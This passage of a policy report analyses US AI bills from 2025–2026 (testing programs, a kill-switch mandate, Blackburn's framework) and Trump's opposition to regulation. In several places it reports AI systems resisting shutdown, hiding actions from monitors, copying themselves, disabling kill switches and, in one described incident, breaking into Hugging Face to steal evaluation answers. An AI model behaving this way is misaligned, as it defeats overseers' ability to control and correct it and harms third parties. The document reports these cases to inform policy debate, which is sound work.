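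The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) uses the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 10^26 operations, but has no size tiers. The Energy Department, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing program. The program would test models for risks such as loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, and "scheming", where a model hides its abilities or tries to escape oversight. Some of the testing would be done by red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses and would have skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or spies.

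Developers would have to take part, and to hand over code, training data and model weights if the department asked. Nobody could release an advanced model without doing so, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully could release its model even if the tests went very badly. The bill also counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company gets access to it, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally.

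The program would mainly produce information. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and then update it every year. The plan could recommend licensing. The department would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence if it seemed likely to emerge, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no provision on state law, so states could continue regulating.

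*Review* (2025), on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, said that the bill provides no new money and gives the department no formal power to regulate. It nonetheless called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of its compulsory disclosures and fines, and expected it to grow into active regulation. That seems right, and the sponsors would probably accept that outcome. The lack of money is a bigger problem for them, since testing frontier models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing. A central store of the leading companies' weights would also be a very attractive target for spies.

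On 15 September, Solender reported that the two senators had written to congressional leaders to press for a vote. They wrote that the summer's attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They argued mainly from what the agents had done, which is stronger evidence than a researcher's forecast.

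Hawley was more relaxed in person, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it". That may be the bill's best chance with Republicans, as it would make an existing practice a legal duty. By the end of the month, though, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's support for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

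### The kill switch bill

The Lieu–Moran bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), addresses a narrower worry, that a company might be unable or unwilling to turn off its own system. It covers companies that offer AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security would have to revisit these definitions every year, so coverage could widen or narrow as the technology changes, unlike under the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

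Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. Unintended behavior that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage would also count.

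After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, ranging from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. The secretary would first consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

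Lieu's main argument, made in an article defending the bill, is that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Lieu wrote that in June Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument", the export controls that blocked Anthropic's models. Officials could only leave the models alone or impose a shutdown with worldwide effects. The argument is persuasive even to someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, because a model that hospitals and banks depend on could also fail in ordinary ways. The bill would direct officials to consider backup systems and the damage a shutdown could do to critical infrastructure.

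The AI Policy Network is one of the groups backing the bill. Its president, Mark Beall, said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." On this view, customers would trust AI with more important work if they knew somebody could stop it. Lieu's office also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

Requiring a kill switch does not guarantee that it will work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* pointed out that a clever model may copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch, and that researchers had already caught models trying all three. A company can cut power to its own servers, but it can't easily switch off a copy running on somebody else's. The bill would work best against a misbehaving model in a data center its developer still controlled.

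It also differs from the FRONTIER Act in when the government can step in. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act before anything had gone wrong if it could show that a very large harm was imminent. Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident, though it could be a harmless one, such as a model tampering with its own monitoring. The two powers could complement each other, but if Congress passed both bills, it would need to adjust the FRONTIER Act's provision making its procedure exclusive.

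### The bill nobody had seen

The fourth proposal had the most powerful sponsors but no public text. Thune, who decides what comes to the Senate floor, was working on it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, which handles much AI legislation. Cruz mentioned the bill on *The View* in the week of the resignation and said legislation was needed to deal with AI's "catastrophic risks".

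The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the resignation had put the three senators, from "opposite ends of the AI debate", behind a single bill. Thune's remark in July contradicts this as far as the bill's origins go, and he was working with Klobuchar even earlier. Aides told Roll Call that the new bill builds on an AI innovation and accountability bill that the two had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz had previously tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost a Senate vote on it 99–1. The resignation may well have encouraged him to talk about catastrophic risks on daytime television, but there is no good evidence that it brought him into the negotiations.

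The same article reported that the bill would let regulators demand safety tests and block models that posed a catastrophic risk. It gave no source for this, and the sponsors had released nothing that could confirm it. If the report is accurate, the Senate's Republican leader was working on a bill about as strong as the FRONTIER Act. But the earlier bill focused on innovation, so this one might equally be milder.

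Thune thought the bill was the "right approach" but said on 15 September that "we'll see" whether "it gets any traction". John Barrasso, his deputy, saw no solution that was ready for a vote. Cruz said the committee was working towards a possible markup, where it would amend the bill and vote on it, but he wondered whether the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations at that point. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and her support could matter a good deal.

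### The four proposals compared

| | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 | Kill switch bill | Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors introduced it | 23 July 2026 | 29 September 2025 | 23 July 2026 | Not yet, as of mid-September |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for the largest | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Companies earning $500 million a year from AI that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Unknown |
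| Main duties | Safety frameworks, audits, outside verification, incident reports | Take part in government testing and hand over materials | Keep a working means of shutdown, report incidents | Unknown |
| Agency | Commerce | Energy | Homeland Security | Unknown |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Only if the developer refuses to take part | Yes, after an incident | Unknown |
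| State AI laws | Overrides those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Remain | Remain | Unknown |

The choice of agency affects how much the public would learn about the tests. The Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers, and Trahan wanted it in charge so that the work would happen "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security agencies. The Energy Department's tests would be partly classified, and S. 2938 would not require it to publish the results. Secrecy makes sense for a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, but the public would have to trust the government about the results of the other tests.

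### Would they have dealt with the July attack?

The sponsors of all three published bills cited rogue agents in arguing for them, so it is fair to test the bills against the Hugging Face attack. According to Semafor, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to an evaluation of their hacking ability.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define, within 72 hours of learning what had happened. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because stealing test answers falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Officials might still have argued that the same agents could do something much worse next. Regular outside checks on internal use might have helped more, if a verifier had noticed beforehand that the test environment was weak.

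S. 2938 might have given the government an early idea of how well the models could hack. It would not have stopped OpenAI from testing them on its own premises, because that isn't deployment under the bill.

The kill switch bill makes an exception for anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", presumably so that companies can provoke bad behavior in the laboratory without having to report it as an incident. But this attack began in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could have used the exception. The government's lawyers could have replied that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and that a test no longer meets it once the model is inside another company's systems. The government's reading seems better, but Lieu and Moran could easily have settled the question by ending the exception when a model gets out of the test environment.

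None of these bills would have compensated Hugging Face. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for making AI companies liable for attacks by their agents. The next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Liability would give companies a financial reason to secure their tests, regardless of which agency oversaw them. It would be less useful against the disaster that Coxon described, which might leave no one alive to sue.

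### The coalition letter

On 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter and published it (ARI, 2026). The other organizations included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and groups that work mainly on AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project signed as an individual. The signatories cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", so Coxon had become part of their case.

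The signatories called three demands the minimum for any federal framework. They wanted the government, not companies, to set binding and enforceable safety standards. They wanted mandatory independent evaluations of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or publicly. They also wanted federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to add stricter rules.

None of the three published bills meets all of these demands. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close on the first two. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each company would still choose the risk thresholds in its own framework. Outside verification would be compulsory for the largest developers at least twice a year and would cover internal use, but it wouldn't have to come before a release. The bill fails the third because it would override the states on the subjects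 the letter is about.

S. 2938 would leave state law in place and have the government carry out the evaluations. But it sets no safety standard, and its definition of deployment excludes internal use. The kill switch bill would also leave state AI laws in place. Its one binding standard would require a company to be able to shut its system down, and it does not require regular evaluations. Three of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute, had nonetheless supported it in July, presumably as a useful first step.

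The simplest way to satisfy the letter would be to pass the FRONTIER Act without its section on state law and require verification before release. That would please Cantwell, who opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was too weak. But it would also remove the uniform national standard, which Obernolte and Peters had both cited as a reason to support the bill, and give Republicans less reason to vote for it.

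## Senator Blackburn's op-ed and her federal AI bill

Senator Marsha Blackburn also wanted a single national rulebook, but hers would place many more obligations on AI companies than the FRONTIER Act would. In September 2026 she wrote an op-ed urging Congress to act, but that month's news coverage hardly mentioned it and concentrated on Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. Her January and April columns on AI predate Coxon's resignation, so they aren't evidence of what she thought of him, but they help explain the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the bill she had been promoting since December 2025.

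Blackburn criticizes technology companies but does not write as an opponent of AI. In January, *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI* (Blackburn, 2026) praised Nashville health companies for using it in diagnosis and scheduling, and Tennessee factories for using it to spot defects. In her April column, *America needs one rulebook for artificial intelligence*, she wrote that almost every other industry has to make its products safe by design, from airplanes to coffee pots. She called Big Tech the "one exception" and said children had suffered most.

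### The 2025 moratorium vote

Blackburn's influence on AI policy comes largely from a fight she won in the summer of 2025. In May, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Cruz led the campaign for a Senate version that would have cost states federal money if they regulated AI. Chow (2025) wrote in *Marsha Blackburn*, a profile for TIME, that Congress "came very close" to freezing state regulation. TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

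The tax bill needed only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could delete the moratorium if every Democrat joined them. Blackburn first tried to soften it, agreeing with Cruz on 29 June to a five-year version that would spare state laws protecting children and artists, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have negated the exemption, since most laws that restrain a company also burden it. The next day she abandoned the deal, then joined Cantwell in moving to delete the moratorium. The Senate agreed early on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1.

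The margin exaggerates how many senators wanted to regulate AI, because even Cruz voted to delete the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. But the vote showed how hard it would be to override state laws while Congress had no federal law to replace them.

Blackburn made that argument in a column the same month, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators*, which described the states as "standing in the gap". Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Arkansas had acted against AI-generated sexual images of real people, and North Dakota had banned the use of AI-powered robots and drones for stalking. Blackburn wrote that states had every right to do this until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her online safety bill for children.

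Her later support for a national rulebook was therefore consistent with her earlier position. She and Cruz both accept preemption, but she wants it to come with the federal protections. A CQ Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax in March described her as a critic of proposals by Cruz and others to limit state regulation without a federal law.

### A bill in Trump's name

Trump's executive order of December 2025 gave Blackburn an opportunity to advance her federal AI bill. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would also protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. Those aims match what Blackburn calls the "four Cs": children, conservatives, creators and communities. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the match was no coincidence, as Blackburn had discussed a national framework with Trump, who suggested that she work with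 David Sacks, his AI adviser.

Senator Marsha Blackburn published a section-by-section summary of the bill on 19 December, eight days after Trump signed the order. Her office presented the bill in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as a way to "codify" the order, or turn it into law. The bill's name begins "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance", which forms the acronym TRUMP.

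The full text followed on 18 March 2026 as a 291-page discussion draft. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that Blackburn had been working with the White House on it and wanted to lead the Senate's work on AI. But the White House did not endorse the draft. When asked whether it supported her, a spokesperson said only that it was having "productive conversations with legislators", according to The Daily Signal's *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook* (2026). Two days after the draft was released, the White House published its own framework.

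### The duty of care

The most important part of the draft for AI developers is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm in how they design, develop and operate their products. According to the summary in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the draft would also let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous product.

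If a chatbot spent weeks encouraging a depressed teenager to hurt himself, and he did, his parents could sue the developer. They would probably argue that the company could have foreseen the harm, because chatbots had done this before, and that a reasonable company would have trained the model to stop or alerted someone. The developer might answer that it had taken those precautions, but another company had removed them before offering the chatbot to the public. A company that substantially modifies a system, or intentionally misuses it, could also be liable. The court would decide what was reasonable, and its decision would influence what other companies did.

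This differs from the FRONTIER Act, which would make companies publish plans and submit to outside checks but gives injured people no similar route to compensation. With lawsuits, nobody in Washington has to anticipate every danger or write a rule for it, but lawsuits are slow, and companies may not know for years what the law requires of them.

Blackburn would also end Section 230, a 1996 law that generally prevents people from suing websites over what their users post. Repeal would matter most to social media companies. Its effect on AI developers is less clear, because users don't write a chatbot's replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover text generated by AI.

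### Children, creators, conservatives and communities

Most of the child safety provisions come from the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, which Blackburn had already introduced with Democratic support. Platforms would have to take reasonable care that the features they use to keep children online don't cause harms such as mental illness and severe harassment. Parents would get control over privacy settings, and companies could not do market research on children under 13. The draft also includes the GUARD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or romance.

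The draft would settle an expensive legal dispute in creators' favor. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of copyrighted books, songs and articles, often without permission, and argue that this is "fair use", an exception to copyright. In June 2025, a federal judge accepted that argument for books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, but not for pirated copies. Under the draft, unauthorized training would not be fair use. Copyright owners could use subpoenas to find out whether a company had trained on their work, and people would be liable for distributing AI imitations of someone's voice or appearance without consent. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the Authors Guild among the groups that welcomed the draft.

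The provisions for conservatives respond to what Blackburn calls a consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures. Outside auditors would check AI systems for discrimination based on political affiliation. They would find this difficult, because people who disagree about politics often disagree about which answer is neutral. Federal agencies could buy only language models that answered factual questions truthfully and did not favor an ideology, which Trump had already required by executive order.

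The draft's provisions on communities would require certain companies and federal agencies to report quarterly on layoffs and other effects of AI on jobs. The Energy Department would make agreements with data center owners to protect other customers from higher electricity prices, and owners that refused could lose access to federal incentives. Americans had turned against data centers by September, so this part of the draft was probably more popular then than when Blackburn wrote it.

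### What it would do about catastrophic risk

The part of the draft closest to Coxon's warning is also listed under communities, as a single item in the summary from Blackburn's office. The Energy Department would run an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" to test advanced systems and collect data on how likely they were to escape human control or become an adversary's weapons. The item appears alongside electricity bills and layoffs, which suggests that catastrophic risk was one of her concerns but not the main one.

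The testing program in Blackburn's draft has the same name and purpose as the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, and she has said she built the draft partly from other members' bills. If she kept the details of S. 2938, her program would share its main weaknesses, the lack of a pass mark and the exemption for internal use.

The duty of care might fill some of that gap. A developer that ignored alarming test results would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable, and public warnings of catastrophe from the companies' own employees have made that defense harder too. But her office's summary describes a duty to prevent harm "to users", and the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model that helped to cause it.

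The separate right to sue over defective products seems broader, and it could have mattered after the July attack. Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI models that broke into its systems, but it could have argued that they were defective or unreasonably dangerous. OpenAI might have replied that models in an internal test were not yet products. Even so, Hugging Face would have had an argument, which the FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 and the kill switch bill would not have given it.

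Blackburn's comparison with coffee pots and airplanes is least convincing for frontier models. Engineers know a great deal about how planes can fail, and regulators know how to test them. But Marks wrote that no method for training good behavior into a model works robustly. If the best available precautions are not enough, a company could take reasonable care and still release something dangerous. Sanders and Casar would forbid the model, whereas Blackburn's draft would mostly leave a court to decide afterwards whether the company had been careful enough.

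### Her differences with the White House

The White House framework and Blackburn's draft both call for one national standard, but they differ on who is responsible for a chatbot's safety. *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Blackburn would make the developer responsible, while the White House would put the responsibility on parents.

Blackburn and the White House also disagree about state laws on child safety. Her federal rules would let states add stricter ones, while the White House's would not. For example, if Congress required chatbot companies to offer parental controls, a state could also make them verify users' ages under Blackburn's approach but not under the White House's.

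MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the draft would override state laws. That description is incomplete because, under the floor, a chatbot company could still face different child safety rules in each state. This also weakens Blackburn's slogan of "one rulebook", but she evidently thinks it is an acceptable tradeoff. So does Houchin, the Indiana Republican who helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. She told Mitchell that states are "way more nimble" than the federal government in responding to parents.

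House Republican leaders were another obstacle. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had passed its own version of KOSA, which lacked the duty of care and included broad language blocking conflicting state laws. Blackburn said the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act were her red lines. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that later signed the coalition letter to Thune and Schumer, expected House leaders to try to remove her main protections. He thought the two children's bills might pass both chambers if she separated them from the rest.

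She has been careful to avoid a quarrel with Trump over any of this. PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote in March that she was "at pains to avoid openly clashing with the administration". She told Mitchell that Trump had specifically asked her to write the bill and that she had spoken to him directly while preparing it. After the White House released its framework, her Senate website said that she "strongly supports" his vision for AI and the six objectives in it.

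That became more awkward in September, when Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Blackburn's draft includes a testing program that treats loss of control as a possibility worth measuring, and rules on electricity prices based on the premise that people near data centers have a legitimate complaint.

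The contradiction is only partial. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary could still support testing, because good results would help to prove them right, and most of the draft concerns children, copyright and political bias. Trump can also ask for a bill without promising to sign it. But Roll Call reported on 15 September that he still opposed regulation, even though the bill bears his name.

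### The case that it would hold back innovation

Some of the draft's harshest critics, including the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, agree with Blackburn that the country needs a single standard. The day after she released the text, the group, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, published a response. Its *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026) called the draft heavy-handed, said it would remove the space that AI needs to flourish, and argued that it was at odds with Trump's December order. In April, the group's *Profile in Cowardice* (2026) went further, describing her proposals as among the "most sweeping threats to AI innovation".

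Blackburn can cite the order's passage on children, censorship, copyrights and communities in her favor, and the Alliance can cite the words "minimally burdensome". Her 291-page bill is hard to describe that way because it includes a duty of care, political audits, quarterly job reports and a new right to sue.

The Foundation for American Innovation named more specific problems in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It conceded that the draft contained an "occasional reasonable idea" but said its core would do irreparable damage to American technological leadership. Its objections included the copyright rule and a provision telling the Energy Department to study nationalization, or government ownership. Under S. 2938, the department would consider something similar as one option for controlling superintelligence.

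The objection to the study seems overstated, because a study would not give the government power to take over anything. The copyright objection is much stronger. A frontier developer might have to license an enormous number of works, remove them from its training data or risk lawsuits from their owners. Large companies could afford some licenses, but smaller ones might not. The rule could slow American AI more than the draft's testing program would, and it would affect safe and dangerous models alike. Someone who wants slower progress for safety's sake might welcome the delay, although Blackburn proposed the rule to protect artists and writers.

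Blackburn's answer on innovation is that the existing mix of state laws is itself an obstacle, and that the draft would replace much of it. The draft would also help researchers directly by creating places to test AI at the national laboratories, holding prize competitions, and setting up a shared national resource to give students, universities and small businesses access to computing power and data. These measures would be useful, but they wouldn't do much to offset a frontier developer's legal costs. The shared resource would depend on donations from federal agencies and private companies, so its size would be uncertain.

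Some House members had a different objection, that a duty of care would infringe free speech. Blackburn replied that protecting children is not an infringement and that "the court has spoken", referring to cases in New Mexico and Los Angeles that had gone against social media companies, including Meta, over harm to children's mental health. Those cases support her claim that design choices can hurt children, but they concerned social media rather than chatbots and don't settle whether a federal duty of care would be constitutional. A court could still find some applications of her bill unconstitutional.

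Nathan Leamer, who campaigns for AI innovation, mocked the draft as the "name, image, and likeness" version of the White House framework. But Mike Davis, who founded the conservative legal group Article III Project, said Blackburn had followed Trump's lead: "President Trump is leading. Senator Blackburn is delivering."

### The bill's chances and her run for governor

In April, Senator Marsha Blackburn told Mitchell that her bill was "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee". She expected "additions and subtractions" and hoped that Congress would enact a framework by the fall. But in August her office still described the bill as a discussion draft. The bill's breadth was one obstacle. ArcaMax reported that several committees could claim jurisdiction over parts of it, and that most of the bills it incorporated had not yet had a markup.

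Coxon's resignation seems to have helped a rival bill more than Blackburn's. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to people following the negotiations, the bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its sponsors had the advantage of controlling the Commerce Committee and the Senate's schedule. Blackburn's best prospect was probably to get parts of her draft into another bill or to pass the children's measures separately. Cruz, whom she had beaten in 2025, had promised to move KOSA forward, so she had his help at least on the children's measures.

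She was also running for governor of Tennessee, and The Washington Times had noted in January that 2026 might be her last year in Congress. Her Senate term runs until January 2031, but if she became governor, another senator would have to take up the bill in the next Congress. A governor signs or vetoes state bills, so she would have a direct interest in how many of Tennessee's AI laws Congress left in force.

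## President Trump's case against regulation and slowing down

Blackburn had put Trump's name on her bill, but after Coxon resigned, Trump argued that AI companies needed no new restrictions from Congress. He made the argument mostly in short social media posts full of capital letters and insults, but many people in business and politics share his position. They believe that AI will bring enormous growth and determine which country leads the world, and that the people asking for limits are wrong about the danger and perhaps dishonest about their reasons.

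### From "negative forces" to "hoax"

Trump's first response was fairly mild. By 11 September he had mostly brushed the concerns aside and said the country must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). He worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win".

On 13 September, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the industry needed more regulation. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) quoted his reply that America was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI, wins". He added that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, without explaining who they were. According to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026), he said they were "bringing up things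 that won't happen".

Trump was much harsher the next morning in a post on Truth Social, his social network. The only control AI needed, he wrote, "is a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Ewall-Wice, 2026, *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*). He claimed that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad or "potentially bad" things, and that Amodei was now posing as a "perfect little angel". After the line about a "SICK conspiracy" he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He ended with a threat: "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!"

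In a second post, Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments (Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). Three more posts followed in quick succession, in which he called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse*, 2026).

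On the same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at the All In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The two men agreed that there was too much alarm about AI, according to ABC News. Huang understands the technology far better than most people, but AI companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown.

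Trump's position on Sunday was easier to defend than his position on Monday. In Ireland on Sunday, he predicted that the feared disasters would not happen and left room for some guardrails. On Monday, he described himself as the only guardrail and suggested that anyone who disagreed might belong to a conspiracy.

Trump also uses the word "hoax" very loosely. Basu noted that he has applied it to climate change, the Epstein files and the rising cost of living. He seems to mean that opponents exaggerate something to hurt him, not that they made it up, since nobody doubts that the impeachments he called hoaxes took place. This claim about their motives could be true of some of them even if AI were extremely dangerous. The comparison with climate change doesn't help his case either, because the planet has warmed roughly as scientists predicted decades ago.

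### The people he was answering

Coxon had started the argument, but Trump was mainly answering the executives. ABC News, which carried the Associated Press report, described the posts as pushing back against Amodei, Altman and Musk. Trump's remarks in Ireland also came the day after Amodei's essay. He named Amodei, but none of his remarks that reporters quoted in those days named Coxon. The warning to "Leakers" may have been partly aimed at people like Coxon, though Coxon had mostly described his colleagues' opinions.

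Trump already had a quarrel with Amodei's company, Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried to label it a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Trump was on better terms with Altman, whom he had met the previous week on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas, according to an anonymous source in the same report. The morning post named Amodei but not Altman, although the two were by then asking for similar things.

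Some of what Trump wrote applies only to executives. He asked why business leaders would want regulation, and a reader can reasonably wonder about Amodei's motives. But the question doesn't apply to Coxon, who didn't run a company and had no rivals to hold back.

### Growth and the cost of delay

Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", as Stan reported. The best version of this claim is that AI's gains would be large enough to make each year of delay a large loss, even if they don't exceed those from electricity or the steam engine. Companies would put off building data centers and power plants, and patients would wait longer for any medicines that AI helps to discover.

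Bolt (2026), in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, made a conservative case for this view on the news site Townhall. In 2025, Amodei predicted that within five years AI might eliminate up to half of junior office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Bolt replied that AI-related activity had been linked to about a million new American jobs, more than the layoffs that companies had attributed to AI. On this argument, people who raised false alarms about jobs deserve less trust when they warn about extinction.

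Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so nobody can call it false yet, though it is fair to judge forecasters by their record. Some of the new jobs may also be in construction and could disappear once the data centers are finished. Still, the figures show that the boom had created work so far, which is a good reason to consider what would be lost by stopping it.

Trump's own example was weaker. He wrote that Google wanted to build "a massive Plant in Finland" because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data center sites the week before, but Stan noted that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits. Building permits are also separate from safety tests for models, so Congress could make permits easier to get while requiring the tests.

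Whether slowing down is justified depends almost entirely on how big the danger is. If a one-year slowdown reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, given a world population of about 8 billion, and hardly any amount of growth would justify refusing it. If it reduced the chance by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and delaying new medicines by a year could easily cause more deaths than that. So even if Trump is right about growth, his policy is justified only if he is also right that the danger is negligible.

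### Whoever wins AI

Bolt explained "whoever wins AI, wins" as a claim about economic strength, military dominance and global power. The leading country would also become the place where other countries go for research, medicine and investment. This version sounds like claims people have made about many technologies, where the followers usually caught up.

A better reason to think AI is different is that it could speed up AI research. The country with the best models could then build still better ones sooner, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up gives this idea some support. A president who accepted this argument would be reluctant to give up even a small lead.

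But Amodei wanted to slow down for the same reason. A technology powerful enough to decide which country dominates the world would be very dangerous if its developers lost control of it, so Trump can't easily say AI is that powerful while dismissing fear of it as absurd.

Trump could resolve the contradiction by arguing that AI will be immensely powerful but will obey people. Huang and many engineers who dislike the talk of doom may well believe something like this. The dispute would then be about whether developers can keep control, and on that question Trump gave only his assurance about the robots. The July attack shows that control can fail at a leading company, although it doesn't show that later models will escape permanently.

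Trump's slogan describes what the winner of the race would gain. It doesn't show how close the race is or whether slower American progress would put China ahead.

### China and the "SICK conspiracy"

Trump wrote of the conspiracy that "the only one that is happy about it is China". A weaker claim is quite plausible. If alarm persuades Americans but nobody in China to stop building data centers, Chinese companies gain ground and their government has reason to be pleased. This can happen without China being involved or anyone in America wanting it.

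Trump argued that the restraint would be one-sided, claiming that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "just announced" a hands-off policy on AI. Stan pointed out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced it. Information Age, citing Reuters, expected a tentative meeting between the two presidents on 24 September to include possible cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI.

The administration had a better answer in the Carolina Principles. According to Bolt, all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, agreed to them in August. Under the principles, governments should avoid creating new AI regulators, rely on existing laws for each industry, and limit new rules to "genuinely novel, demonstrated harms". If everyone regulates lightly, no country gains by regulating less than the others. Bolt admitted that enforcement would be a problem, and the principles aren't binding.

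Their test for new rules may also help Trump less than he would like. The July attack was novel, and it harmed Hugging Face. A government that applied the principles could still reject a pause, because a pause would be aimed at disasters that haven't happened, but it would have some reason to make rules about securing tests.

As for domestic opposition, voters' anger about data centers and electricity bills explains most of it without a conspiracy.

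### Why executives would ask for rules

Trump asked when in the history of business anyone had seen "the Leaders of an Industry call for Regulation" that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" if the government strongly enforced it. He offered the lack of precedent as a sign that something was wrong with the executives' request.

One possible answer is that the rules would not ruin them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and its smaller rivals complained that restrictions on advertising would protect its lead. A large AI company might welcome safety requirements that a startup couldn't afford. Bolt suspected something like this, writing that a frightening warning also gives a company influence over policy and gives the public a reason to let it "conveniently dominate" the technology.

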